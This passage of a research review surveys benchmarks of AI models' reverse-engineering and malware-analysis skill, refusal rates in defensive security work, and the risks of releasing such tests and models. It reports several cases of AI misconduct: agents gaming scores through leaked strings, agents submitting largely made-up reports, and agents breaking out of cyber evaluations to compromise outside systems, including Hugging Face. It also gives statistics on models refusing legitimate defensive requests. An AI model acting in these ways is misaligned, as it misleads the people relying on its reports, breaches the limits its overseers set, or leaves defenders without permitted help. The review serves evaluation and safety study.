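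The test still covered only one piece of malware in a small number of runs, and the human operators intervened at important points. It will also be harder to repeat as a test of unfamiliar malware, because future models may learn the answers in training from SentinelLABS's published findings and the annotated files it is sharing from its best run.

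## How do current models perform, and what do refusals hide?

In 2022, Codex did no better than chance on programs of at most a few hundred lines. The fullest evidence on today's models comes from SRE-Bench, which Spence and colleagues released in August 2026 and later revised. Like the 2022 test set, it mixes malware with harmless software, so readers can compare a model's results on the two. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped write it, and eight of the eleven models it covers come from OpenAI or Anthropic. All grading is automated, which leaves little room for favouritism, but outsiders can't inspect the private test programs.

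### Nineteen programs in five domains

| Domain | The program | The agent's job | Programs | Binaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network protocols | A client for an encrypted private protocol | Write a client that takes a live server through its stages | 4 | 64 |
| Games | A 20-floor dungeon game | Trigger six hidden behaviours that the manual omits | 4 | 64 |
| File formats | A compressor with no decompressor | Write the decompressor and recover six archives | 4 | 64 |
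| Malware | A safe imitation with six kinds of malicious behaviour | Write a tool that cleans up after it | 4 | 64 |
| Firmware | Software for a fictional locked microcontroller | Gain fuller and fuller control of the device | 3 | 6 |

Each binary carries six tasks, which makes 1,572 in all. An agent that completes all six has fully solved the binary.

Many of the 262 binaries are versions of the same program, so they are not independent tests. Outside the firmware domain, every program comes in 16 versions. Eight differ in how the researchers compiled the program and whether they stripped it, and the other eight are protected against analysis. The programs within a domain also appear to be one design written in different languages (C, C++, Rust and Go). A malware score therefore measures how well a model handled one design of imitation malware, and another design might have produced a different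 score.

The researchers ran agents on unfinished programs to find ways to score points without doing the analysis. One agent found a hidden behaviour by searching the file for readable text, which still included the behaviour's internal name. The researchers removed the name and added an automatic check for similar leaks.

### Scores by domain

Spence and colleagues ran eight models with their normal safeguards on. The table shows the average number of tasks each model completed, out of six, counting only runs that produced something to grade.

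| Model | Fully solved | Protocols | File formats | Games | Malware | Firmware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.3% | 4.84 | 6.00 | none graded | 5.72 | none graded |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 4.88 | 4.16 | 3.57 | 2.06 | 6.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 26.9% | 3.05 | 3.08 | 2.69 | 0.19 | 1.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 3.00 | 1.61 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 4.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.8% | 1.42 | 0.81 | 1.34 | 0.31 | 3.17 |
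| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.8% | 1.59 | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 1.33 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.9% | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.83 |

Models' scores on harmless programs did not reliably predict their scores on malware. Claude Fable 5.1 completed about half of the protocol tasks and almost none of the malware tasks, so a test with only one kind of task would have given a misleading picture of its skill. GPT-6 Astra scored higher on malware than on protocols, so the malware tasks aren't harder for every model.

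DAPLab's *SRE-Bench*, a project page from Columbia University, reports that the best of the five models in an earlier version of the benchmark fully solved 31.5% of the binaries. GPT-5.6 Sol has the same figure in the current table. The revision added Astra, which changed the impression the benchmark gives of frontier models from mostly failing to mostly succeeding.

The stronger models also depend much less on names. Stripping a binary lowered the scores of the four weakest models by between 50% and 71%, and those of Sol, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 by between 10% and 15%. It did not lower Astra's score. Codex, by contrast, had gone from mostly right to mostly wrong about the PID controller when the function names were removed.

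Protection against analysis separated the models more sharply. When the programs were all compiled the same way, Fable 5.1 averaged 5.33 without protection and 0.32 with it, while Astra lost only 0.10 points. Fable's score of 3.05 on protocols therefore probably combines near-perfect results on the unprotected half with near-zero results on the protected half. An analyst with an unprotected file would get much better results from Fable than the average suggests.

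### Why the malware scores may be too low

The grading rules differ between domains, and the malware rules are among the strictest. To earn the point for each kind of malicious behaviour, the agent's cleanup tool must remove the malicious material, leave harmless material alone and stop the behaviour from coming back. If the tool alters anything that was there before the infection, it scores zero for the whole binary.

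If a tool met each of the three conditions 80% of the time, independently, it would earn a given point only 51% of the time (0.8³), before any penalty for a damaged file. An agent that had understood all six behaviours could still score zero by deleting one innocent file. The penalty makes sense because without it a tool that deleted everything would get full marks, and a real cleanup tool that destroyed its user's files would be worse than none. But under this scoring, a high malware score is strong evidence that the agent understood the malware, while a low score is only weak evidence that it didn't.

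Spence and colleagues suggest that the strict grading may contribute to the low scores. With the added sentence explaining the grading, Claude Opus 5.5's overall success rate rose from 76.3% to 82.1%. The sentence concerned only the malware tasks, about a quarter of the benchmark. If those tasks account for the whole rise, the model's success rate on malware went from about 60% to 84%. That would mean a good part of its failures came from misunderstanding the task and had little to do with reading binaries.

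Adding the same explanatory sentence hardly helped Claude Mythos 5.1, whose overall rate rose from 53.3% to 53.9%. Even with the explanation, it fully solved only 8% of the malware binaries per attempt, so unclear instructions can't explain a failure that large.

### Three compressors and the trouble with public code

Spence and colleagues compared three compression programs to find out whether a private benchmark was worth more than 5,000 hours of expert work. They gave two models the same kind of task on each program, using the same eight unprotected builds.

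| Program | Model | Builds fully solved | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, written from scratch (about 1,100 lines) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 of 8 | $0.90 | 4.5 min |
| | GPT-5.5 | 8 of 8 | $1.60 | 7.0 min |
| Public compressor with about 200 lines changed | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 of 8 | $2.19 | 9.9 min |
| | GPT-5.5 | 8 of 8 | $2.78 | 10.8 min |
| Large, written from scratch | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 8 | $31.45 | 94.6 min |
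| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 8 | $24.37 | 97.4 min |

The first two programs don't distinguish the models. Changing a couple of hundred lines of a well-known program is an easy way to make a new test, but both models solved the one made this way every time, in about ten minutes. The researchers think the models recognized the program, since most of its source code is public and they have probably trained on it. Other benchmarks may have the same weakness. By the researchers' count, 39 of the 48 programs in CREBench, an earlier test of reverse engineering, are light modifications of open-source projects.

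However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recognition. The large private program combines six modified compression algorithms with its own method of error correction, so it is probably more complicated than the public compressor as well as less familiar. The experiment didn't include a private program as complicated as the public one. If models found such a program easy too, complexity would explain most of the gap. The experiment does show that both an unfamiliar program and a lightly edited public one can be too easy, so a high score on either is hard to interpret.

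### Smaller tests, and where agents get stuck

Two tests from 2026 use much shorter programs. One, *CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, May 2026), uses "crackmes", small puzzles for practising reverse engineering in which the solver has to find a password or other input that the program accepts. David and Gervais generated twelve puzzles, each 17 to 54 lines long, added eight public ones, and deliberately left out malware. An agent had five minutes and three submissions for each puzzle.

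| Model | New puzzles solved | Public puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11 of 12 | 3 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 of 12 | 2 of 8 |
| Kimi K2 | 5 of 12 | 1 of 8 |

GPT-5.5 solved 92% of the new puzzles but only 3.8% of the binaries in SRE-Bench, where it had up to six hours. The contrast supports Spence and colleagues' view that results on toy programs don't carry over to large ones, although the tasks differ in more than length.

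All three models did worse on the public puzzles, even though solutions to some of them may be online. Possible contamination evidently doesn't guarantee a high score when the programs are harder and time is short. In every failed run, on new and public puzzles alike, the agent submitted nothing. Some agents had found the code that checks the password but kept exploring until time ran out. The scores might be quite different with a longer time limit.

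*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, September 2026) investigates where agents fail. It tested nine somewhat older models from the Claude and GPT-5 families on 88 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must recover hidden text (the flag) from a program. Of the challenges, 27 came from picoCTF, a competition for school students, and 61 from the harder NYU-CTF collection. Solve rates ranged from 44.7% for GPT-5.3 Codex to 62.4% for Claude Opus 4.7, and neither larger nor newer models were reliably better.

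The researchers divided the work into eight stages, from identifying the file type to producing the flag, and recorded which stages each run reached. Simple rules detected the mechanical stages. A language model without access to the run's outcome judged the stages that depend on understanding, and 88% of its judgements matched a human expert's.

| Stage reached, on NYU-CTF | Successful runs | Failed runs |
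|---|---|---|
| Understood the program's control flow | 54% | 54% |
| Recognised the core algorithm | 76% | 46% |
| Worked out what a valid input must satisfy | 49% | 19% |
| Built a program to find the answer | 81% | 54% |

Successful and failed runs were equally likely to work out a program's structure, but successful runs were more likely to recognise what the program was computing. That is much the same skill that the PID controller tested in 2022. More resources seldom helped. Raising the spending limit from $3 to $5 per challenge turned 14% of Opus 4.7's failures into successes, and none of the other changes did so for more than 15%.

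The pattern reversed on picoCTF, where agents worked out the conditions a valid input must satisfy in 80% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones. Agents seem to have solved many of the easier challenges with shortcuts, so solving an easy one is weak evidence that the agent understood the program.

Models can sometimes skip the analysis by recalling a challenge's answer from memory. Opus 4.7 produced the exact flag for two of the 27 picoCTF challenges (7.4%) when given only each challenge's description, with no program. No model produced an exact flag for NYU-CTF under the same conditions. Models can therefore memorize one public collection a good deal more than another, so being public isn't a reliable measure of contamination.

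The researchers also renamed the challenges that a model had already solved and ran them again. GPT-5's success rate on NYU-CTF fell from 100% to 70%, while on picoCTF no model lost more than five points. They attribute the drop to reliance on surface clues. But they chose challenges that the model had solved in a single attempt, and some of those successes will have been lucky. A model that solves each challenge 80% of the time would drop 20 points on a second attempt even with the names unchanged. Rerunning the same challenges under their original names would show how much of the drop is due to luck.

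A newer study, *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, October 2026), compares agents with people by giving nine models two small challenges that 48 people had attempted in earlier research. Like the human participants, the models could read the code through a disassembler and decompiler but couldn't run it. A language model marked each written explanation against seven points.

| | First challenge (of 7) | Second challenge (of 7) |
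|---|---|---|
| Top ten people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

Three models scored within one point of the best people and worked four to seven times as fast. The other models fell well short on at least one challenge. The researchers chose the top ten people by points per minute, which slightly favors the models because it could exclude a slow worker with full marks.

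The weaker models struggled partly because they had trouble retrieving the code they needed. Gemma 4 averaged 3.2 on the first challenge when it had to choose which functions to open, and 6.8 when the researchers put the whole decompiled program in its prompt. The strongest models gained little from this. Including the whole program isn't always possible, because some decompiled programs are too long. Among 4,000 real binaries, the share that exceeded a million-token limit ranged from 1.9% to 39.1%, depending on the group.

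Some failures would also be hard for a user to spot. In 12 of the 17 runs that scored zero, the agent made at most two useful requests for information about the program. It still submitted a complete report, most of which it must have made up.

### The runs without a score

The percentages for SRE-Bench leave out runs that produced nothing to grade, either because the model or its provider's filter refused the task or because the run exceeded the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in). Grok 4.5 had most of the context failures. GPT-6 Astra had the most missing runs, 81 of 262, which Spence and colleagues attribute to frequent refusals.

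Astra fully solved 149 of its 181 graded binaries, or 82.3%. If it would have failed every missing run, its rate over the whole benchmark would be 149/262. If it would have succeeded in every one, the rate would be (149 + 81)/262. In general,

solved / all ≤ true rate ≤ (solved + ungraded) / all.

| Model | Graded | Rate among graded | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 82.3% | 56.9% | 87.8% |
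| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 31.5% | 30.5% | 33.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 26.9% | 22.9% | 37.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 12.5% | 12.2% | 14.5% |
| Grok 4.5 | 218 | 0.9% | 0.8% | 17.6% |

Astra leads even in the worst case, because its lowest possible rate is well above every other model's highest. The order of Sol and Fable 5.1 is uncertain because their ranges overlap.

Astra solved 56.9% of the benchmark if refusals count as failures, as they do for a customer. Someone who wants to know what Astra is able to do, perhaps because an attacker might get around its safeguards, can't count refusals as failures and can only conclude that the figure is somewhere between 56.9% and 87.8%.

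Astra's missing runs were not a random sample, so its rate among graded runs isn't a fair estimate of its ability. None of its 64 game runs or six firmware runs produced a score. These account for 70 of its 81 missing runs, so at most 11 were on malware. With its safeguards on, Astra analysed imitation ransomware but got no result on a dungeon game. Spence and colleagues don't explain this. The reason may be that a request to find hidden triggers in a binary looks more like a search for weaknesses than a request to clean up an infection does.

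Fable 5.1 showed the opposite pattern, as nearly all of its 39 missing runs must have been on malware. Its overall average was 2.58 tasks per graded binary. If all 64 of its malware runs had been scored, with an average of 0.19, the overall average could not have been higher than about 2.2. The published averages are consistent only if roughly 25 to 29 of the malware runs had scores. The contrast between 3.05 on protocols and 0.19 on malware is therefore based on fewer than half of the malware binaries, and Fable might have done better or worse on the rest.

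### With the safeguards off

Spence and colleagues also report tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models ran without cyber safeguards. The table shows how often a single attempt fully solved a binary. The domain figures are averages of the published results for each language.

| Model | All | Protocols | File formats | Games | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 94.5% | 99.6% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
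| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 89.8% | 99.6% | 53.5% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 56.8% | 96.5% | 91.4% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 94.1% | 93.8% | 12.5% | 20.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 53.9% | 98.4% | 99.6% | 5.1% | 8.2% |

The last three models have overall rates close to 55%, but these rates average over large differences between domains. The models solved nearly all of the protocols and file formats and few of the games or malware. One likely reason is that an agent can often check its own work in the first two domains. For example, it can compress a file, run its new decompressor and see whether it recovers the original. A hidden behaviour in a game gives no sign when it fires, and an agent cleaning up malware gets no warning about what it has missed.

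The gap of about six points between Astra's 88.0% and its 82.3% doesn't measure the effect of safeguards alone, because the two tests also differed in their agent software and limits. In the first, every model used the same simple agent software, with limits on steps and time. In the second, OpenAI's models used Codex (now the name of OpenAI's coding agent), Anthropic's used Claude Code, and neither had a spending limit.

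Sol's results show how much the rest of the setup could matter. Sol had only eight missing runs, so refusals can explain very little of its performance in the first test. Its success rate was at most 33.6% in the first test but 55.8% in the second. The gap of at least 22 points must have come from the software, the looser limits, some effect of the safeguards short of refusal, or a combination of these.

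On protocols, file formats and malware together, Astra solved 94.1% without safeguards. With them, it solved between 77.6% and 83.3%, depending on whether its 11 missing runs count as failures or successes. Refusals therefore can't explain at least 10.8 points of the gap. The limits probably weren't the main cause, since Astra's graded runs took 18 minutes on average. The remaining possible causes are the agent software and subtler effects of the safeguards. A test that switched off only the safeguards could separate the two.

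The second test also shows that games were Astra's weakest domain, so the runs missing from the first test were mostly ones it would have found hard. Its 82.3% therefore probably overstates what it would have scored on the whole benchmark. If Astra had solved the missing game and firmware runs as often as it did without safeguards, and the other missing runs at its usual rate, it would have scored about 79%.

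The 99.2% that Astra reached with four attempts per binary calls for more caution than the other two figures. For 69 of the binaries, some attempts succeeded and others failed, and only the private grader could show which. An analyst without the grader would have to choose among four different cleanup tools, and Spence and colleagues didn't test whether Astra could do that.

### Refusals in ordinary security work

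Every SRE-Bench program is harmless, so models' refusals on the benchmark protected nobody, though a filter could not reliably detect that. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured needless refusals in a more everyday setting in *Defensive Refusal Bias*. They used 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The students wrote all of the requests as part of their defensive work.

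The models refused 12.2% of them. The rate varied greatly with the kind of work:

| Kind of request | Refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Looking for vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%. These models date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current models refuse. The refusals also include vague advice and suggestions to consult a professional, so the rates would be lower under a narrower definition.

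Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. The words themselves may not have caused the refusals, because students who used them were probably asking about more sensitive things. The researchers did barely better than chance when they predicted refusals from such words and claims to be authorised, but much better when they used a numerical representation of the request's whole meaning.

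Telling the model that the work was authorised didn't reduce refusals. Requests that mentioned the competition or said that the student was on the defending team were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the rest. Attackers make similar claims falsely, and Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to treat them as a sign of misuse. Students may also have been more likely to explain themselves when a request sounded suspicious. To separate the two explanations, the researchers removed the claims from refused requests and tried again, and the rate fell to 13.7%. This suggests that the claims themselves led to refusals, but some of the fall could be chance, because repeating only the refused requests can lower the rate but never raise it.

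The study measured how refusals hinder defenders but didn't include attackers, so it can't show whether a more permissive model would do more good than harm. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that refusal rules can block harmless defensive work while letting through malicious requests whose purpose is disguised. It proposes judging a request by how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much harm could follow, how much it would help defenders, how often legitimate users make such requests and how technically complex the request is. A request to explain what a piece of malware does would have a strong case under these criteria, because defenders routinely need such explanations.

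Refusals may matter more as agents take over the work. A student whose request is refused can reword it or do the job by hand. Campbell and colleagues argue that an agent working alone may have neither option, and could report the task complete while leaving an infected computer as it was. They couldn't test this because each of their conversations contained only one request.

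## What are the risks of studying malware-analysis help?

Providers accept refusing some defenders because an explanation of malware can also help someone who wants to use it. Researchers who study models' malware-analysis skill might also improve it, or release something that does. The evidence for the risks below is uneven, and much of it comes from related work on harmless programs or on agents built to attack.

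### Helping people reuse malware

Someone who could otherwise only run a piece of malware as it is might be able to adapt it if a model explains it to them. How much this matters depends on uplift, meaning how much better a person does with a model's help than without it.

The most careful measurement comes from a study of ordinary reverse engineering, *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts, the same 48 people whose scores Doria and colleagues later compared with those of agents. Each person studied two harmless programs, a small server and an encrypted file manager, each with 26 functions and fewer than 500 lines. They had to explain in writing how someone could access a protected file. They had a language model's help with only one program, chosen at random. The models included GPT-4o, the default,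 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8 and divided the score by the minutes spent. With a model, novices' understanding per minute rose by about 98%, to a level that didn't differ significantly from the experts', while the experts' rate hardly changed.

A doubled rate could mean that novices understood twice as much, or that they understood the same amount in half the time. The paper gives 3.12 as the novices' average score without a model. Its figures for the two programs (3.79 and 2.46) imply practically the same average for all the novices' sessions combined, whether or not they used a model. If both averages are right, the novices understood no more with a model and were only faster. But the paper also gives two different values for the novices' unassisted rate, 0.06 and 0.04 points a minute, so it may have mislabelled some of these averages.

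The clearest gain in speed was on standard algorithms. Experts with a model analysed functions such as Base64 decoding and a well-known encryption routine up to 2.4 times as fast. (The paper also reports this as a 238% decrease in analysis time, which is impossible.) But on two functions with custom logic, experts with a model took more than three times as long as those without one. If the pattern carries over to malware, a model of that generation would help most with the parts that many people can already recognise.

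Basque and colleagues didn't test malicious use. Nobody in the study handled malware, changed a program or tried to use one against anybody, and all of those take skills that the scores don't measure. The "novices" also had about two years' experience on average, so the result is weak evidence about complete beginners, and the models were much weaker than today's. The study supports the modest claim that models can help less experienced people understand small programs faster, but how much they increase misuse, if at all, remains unknown. Measuring that directly would require watching people try to reuse a harmful program or a convincing imitation of one.

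*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reviews reports of misuse from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In these reports, attackers mostly used models to speed up work they already did, including writing and debugging malware, and rarely for new kinds of attack. The paper describes JadePuffer, in July 2026, as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely by itself. These cases show that attackers use models, but they don't show how much the models helped or whether explanations of existing malware played any part.

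Explaining malware also arguably gives attackers little extra help. A person who only wants to run existing malware may not need to understand it, while a person skilled enough to rework it can often read it unaided. Explanations would mainly help people between these two groups, and nobody has a good estimate of how many there are.

### Repurposing released models and datasets

A trained model is easier to misuse than a test result because it is a working tool. In *LLM4CodeRE*, Jelodar, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained language models on code from real Windows malware, then taught them to translate between assembly language and source code in both directions. They posted one of the models online for anyone to download.

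Analysts need to translate assembly into source, which is also the more worrying direction because source code is easier to change than a binary. The posted model's translations compiled and ran within time and memory limits in 86% of cases, compared with 48% for LLM4Decompile, an earlier model. The test didn't require a translation to do what the original program did, so a program that started and did nothing would pass. The test also excluded samples longer than 1,024 tokens, about a quarter of Codex's input limit in 2022, so the result doesn't show how well the model translates long programs.

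In the other direction the models did poorly. The researchers measured how closely the output matched the reference text with

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text).

The system's best version scored 0.27 at translating source code into assembly, so correcting its output would take edits amounting to 73% of the longer text. An ordinary compiler does this translation reliably and for free. An attacker therefore gains almost nothing from the system's current source-to-assembly translation, even though "bidirectional" translation sounds alarming.

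The model probably adds little to what an attacker can already get from Ghidra and general-purpose models. That is a guess, since Jelodar and colleagues didn't compare it with the strongest general models. They also don't discuss misuse; the section headed "Limitations, Ethical Considerations and Future Work" covers file formats, noisy labels and sample length. The time to consider misuse was before posting the model, because anyone who downloads it can keep a copy and run it privately.

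The training data raises a related problem. *SBAN* (2025) describes the collection that Jelodar and colleagues used for most of their experiments. It has more than 3.3 million samples, about 541,000 of them malware, and links binaries, assembly, source code and plain-language descriptions. These links are valuable for teaching a model to explain malware, but a developer could also use them to train a model to generate code from descriptions, which is a risk even if every file was already public.

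### Turning a test into training material

A good benchmark has many tasks and a way to grade them automatically, and a developer needs the same two things to train a model by reinforcement learning. In that method, the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The full title of *KaliBench* (2026), a benchmark for the use of security tools, includes the phrase "verifiable rewards", meaning scores that a computer can assign without a human judge. Tasks made from the templates that Pearce and colleagues used in 2022 can also be scored this way, and the templates could supply endless new ones.

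Developers already train agents on this kind of material. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) cites CTF-Dojo, a 2025 system that trains agents to find vulnerabilities. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark in which agents find and repair flaws in real software, acknowledges that it may advance the ability it measures. It argues in its defence that every flaw was public and fixed before inclusion, and that it rewards repairs as well as discoveries. Using only such flaws means that the benchmark reveals no new ones, but a model that practises on old flaws could still get better at finding new ones.

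Training on a benchmark can also raise an agent's score without raising its skill, for example if the agent learns the quirks of one grader. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of security benchmarks, reports mainly aggregate results, partly because a detailed account of the benchmarks' weaknesses could help people game them. Evaluators therefore risk either making models more capable or wrongly believing that models have become more capable.

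Publishing a benchmark can help defenders, who can train on its tasks too, and a model that gets better at cleaning up infections is mostly beneficial. A few hundred questions are also a tiny fraction of what a large developer can train on. The risk is greatest when a test can generate unlimited tasks and rewards skills closer to attacking than to explaining malware.

### Letting something out

Malware that runs during a test can damage the machine it runs on or spread to others if the isolation fails. An agent can also look for a way out that nobody planned for, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents did in 2026 when they broke out of cyber evaluations and compromised outside systems. Researchers who only paste code into a prompt avoid both dangers while the model answers, but they still have to store the malware and, if they compile it as Pearce and colleagues did, handle working copies.

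Neighbouring work suggests that researchers take this risk more seriously than the others. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, audited 54 papers that present agents for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. Ninety-one per cent described at least one measure to protect the experiment or its immediate target, such as a sandbox or a person who approves commands, and a third described more than one. Such measures prevent accidents, but they don't stop a stranger from later downloading the agent and using it to attack someone else's network. The audit left out benchmarks, so malware-analysis tests may be better or worse.

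### Misleading defenders

A model can waste analysts' time with false alarms and invented details. It can also label malware as harmless, which can leave an infected computer in use. Text inside a program can mislead a model that reads it.

In the study of novices and experts, such errors misled three participants, who each reported a buffer overflow, a common type of memory flaw, that the model had suggested but that didn't exist in the server program. They spent more than twice the average time on the functions concerned. People who asked the model to look for vulnerabilities more often tended to score lower. The ten worst performers also asked the model an average of 3.43 questions about each function they asked about, compared with 1.71 for the ten best. In both cases, people may have asked more because they were already lost.

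But people with a model didn't make more errors overall. Twenty of the 96 written explanations contained a misunderstanding, ten by people with a model and ten by people without. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement, may be harder to deal with. Happe and colleagues warn that analysts who rely on models may lose the expertise they need to notice when one is wrong.

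Their account of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, shows how quickly the burden on maintainers can change. The project's volunteers used to confirm about 15% of the security reports they received. In 2025, the share fell to 5% as people sent reports that models had made up. The project stopped paying for reports in early 2026. Since then, the reports have improved so much that the maintainers spend hours a day on good ones.

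Unlike the other risks, this one is mainly a reason to do more testing. Analysts use models whether or not anyone studies them, and without a test they can't know how often a model's confident verdicts are wrong. But a bad test could make the risk worse, because an inflated score could lead a company to rely on a model that misses malware.

### Do attackers already have the models and the malware?

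The usual defence of this research is that attackers can already get both, so a study gives them little while defenders learn what to expect. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer three useful questions for examining such claims: whether attackers would obtain the knowledge anyway, whether they could apply it, and whether defenders could do something effective with it.

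Attackers can certainly get a great deal of old malware, as the case for testing on historical samples assumes, but not necessarily all of it. Jelodar and colleagues trained the model they posted partly on samples from "internal threat intelligence feeds", so it may reflect malware that was never public.

The claim about models is true for small programs and much weaker for large ones. Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, matched the best people on the two small challenges. On SRE-Bench's large binaries, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also downloadable, fully solved almost none of its graded binaries, while GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI keeps behind its own safeguards, solved most of its graded binaries. Attackers don't have ready access to that ability if the safeguards work, but the providers' abuse reports show that they sometimes fail. Downloadable models are also improving, so the gap between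 them and safeguarded models offers only temporary protection.

According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the people who gain most from publication are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a piece of research but not to discover it themselves. The results for novices and experts fit this idea rather well, since people with some training gained from a model and the experts barely did. But junior defenders are in the same zone as junior attackers, and there are good reasons to think they benefit too. A security company that understands a new sample can send a way of detecting it to all its customers at once, although this doesn't always happen, as the widely missed LOTUSLITE variant showed.

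Happe and colleagues believe that attackers have the advantage in the short term, mainly because attacks cost much less than defence. Their argument is about agents that break into systems, and even for those agents the evidence is mixed. In April 2026, for example, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in its Firefox browser with the help of Claude Mythos Preview, compared with a monthly average of about 21 in 2025. Explaining malware seems to favour defenders more, because they need explanations of unfamiliar programs every day, while an attacker needs one only for code that someone else wrote.

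If most people who would misuse a tool can already get something equally good elsewhere, publishing it does less harm, but it can still do some. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse the tool and 900 of them have an equally good alternative. If 30 of the other 100 have the skill to use it, publication gives those 30 an ability they lacked. Whether 30 is too many depends on what they could do and on how many defenders the tool would help.

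A common variant of the argument is that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If ten groups each release a small improvement because the other nine would have done so anyway, attackers get all ten improvements. USENIX, which runs one of the main computer security conferences, warns researchers in its 2025 ethics guidelines not to assume that the ethical case for earlier work covers their own. Work that was acceptable to release when Codex scored at chance may not be acceptable once a model can follow a whole program.

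### What to publish

The strongest argument for restricting releases is that a release is permanent while models keep improving, and this holds even if attackers already have other tools. An agent that does little harm today may become dangerous when someone swaps in a better model, and its developers can't recall it. Only two of the 54 papers that Happe and Cito audited acknowledged that better models would make their own agents easier to abuse. Fifty-seven per cent recognised that their work was dual-use, but just 15% reported a concrete countermeasure against misuse. The gap narrows under the most generous definitions, which give 96% and 70%. Even so, leaving the decision to each group has not worked very well. Developers can also restrict a release without keeping everything secret. *AEGIS* (2026), which generates attack scenarios for defence exercises, came with its prompts and statistical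 methods but without source code that others could turn into a ready-made attack tool.

Releasing code or data has repeatedly allowed outsiders to find serious mistakes in these tests. Microsoft's researchers found the bug in CyberSOCEval, and Jia and colleagues found that PLCEmbed did far worse on unseen programs. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) withholds details of flaws that have not yet been fixed, and acknowledges that this limits anyone's ability to rerun the study. Restricting models can also hinder defenders. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts much of the world's open AI software, Hugging Face's staff wanted to investigate with Anthropic's Opus. According to Happe and colleagues, the model refused on safety grounds, and the staff had to use a downloadable one instead.

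The two arguments conflict less than they seem to because they apply best to different materials. Other researchers need the questions, grading code and harmless test programs to catch mistakes, and these give an attacker little unless they are good enough to train on. A model trained on malware, or a large collection of malware with every sample explained, is directly useful to whoever has it. The existing-availability argument is a good reason to run the tests but a weaker reason to release something new. By this reasoning, *LLM4CodeRE* would have published its method and results but limited the model to researchers who asked for it, an option the paper doesn't discuss.

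## What safeguards do evaluators use?

A malware-analysis test can cause harm if the malware runs or if the model can do more than write an answer. Test formats differ in which of these they allow.

| Format | Does the malware run during the test? | Can the model act? |
|---|---|---|
| Code pasted into a prompt | No | No |
| Questions about a recorded sandbox report | No, it ran earlier | No |
| Agent with a decompiler but no way to run the target | No | Yes, as far as its tools allow |
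| Agent that can run the target | Yes | Yes, as far as its tools allow |

When a model answers a question about pasted code, the worst immediate result is misleading or dangerous text, and a person would still have to act on it. An agent carries out its own decisions, sometimes hundreds of them, before anyone reads them.

A safeguard can work well and still leave a test dangerous. For example, replacing live malware with something harmless does not restrain an agent that has an internet connection.

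### Choosing material that can't do damage

Evaluators can remove most of the danger from malware by giving the model source code or a recorded report instead of a working program. The drawback is that someone else has already chosen the evidence the model sees.

Recorded reports can also contain traces of the machine that ran the malware. *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments* (Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues, 2012) describes running 10,670 samples and examining their network traffic. In more than a third of the active malware families, at least one sample sent out an identifying detail of the test machine, such as its network address or user name.

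Recording malware in a sandbox and benign programs on people's ordinary computers can spoil a mixed test, because a model could then sort the recordings by traces of the machine. Rossow and colleagues were able to check seven earlier studies for a closely related mistake, and found that five had merged traffic from sandboxed malware with traffic from real networks. Running the benign programs in the same sandbox avoids the problem.

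A disarmed sample is a real malware file altered so that it won't run. *SOREL-20M* (Harang and Rudd, 2020) describes a collection of 9,919,251 disarmed Windows files, which the security companies Sophos and ReversingLabs released for research. *EMBER2024* (2025), which presents a later malware dataset, calls SOREL-20M the first large labelled dataset to include disarmed malware. Sophos disarmed each file by overwriting two entries in its header, which Windows reads before starting a program, and left the code unchanged.

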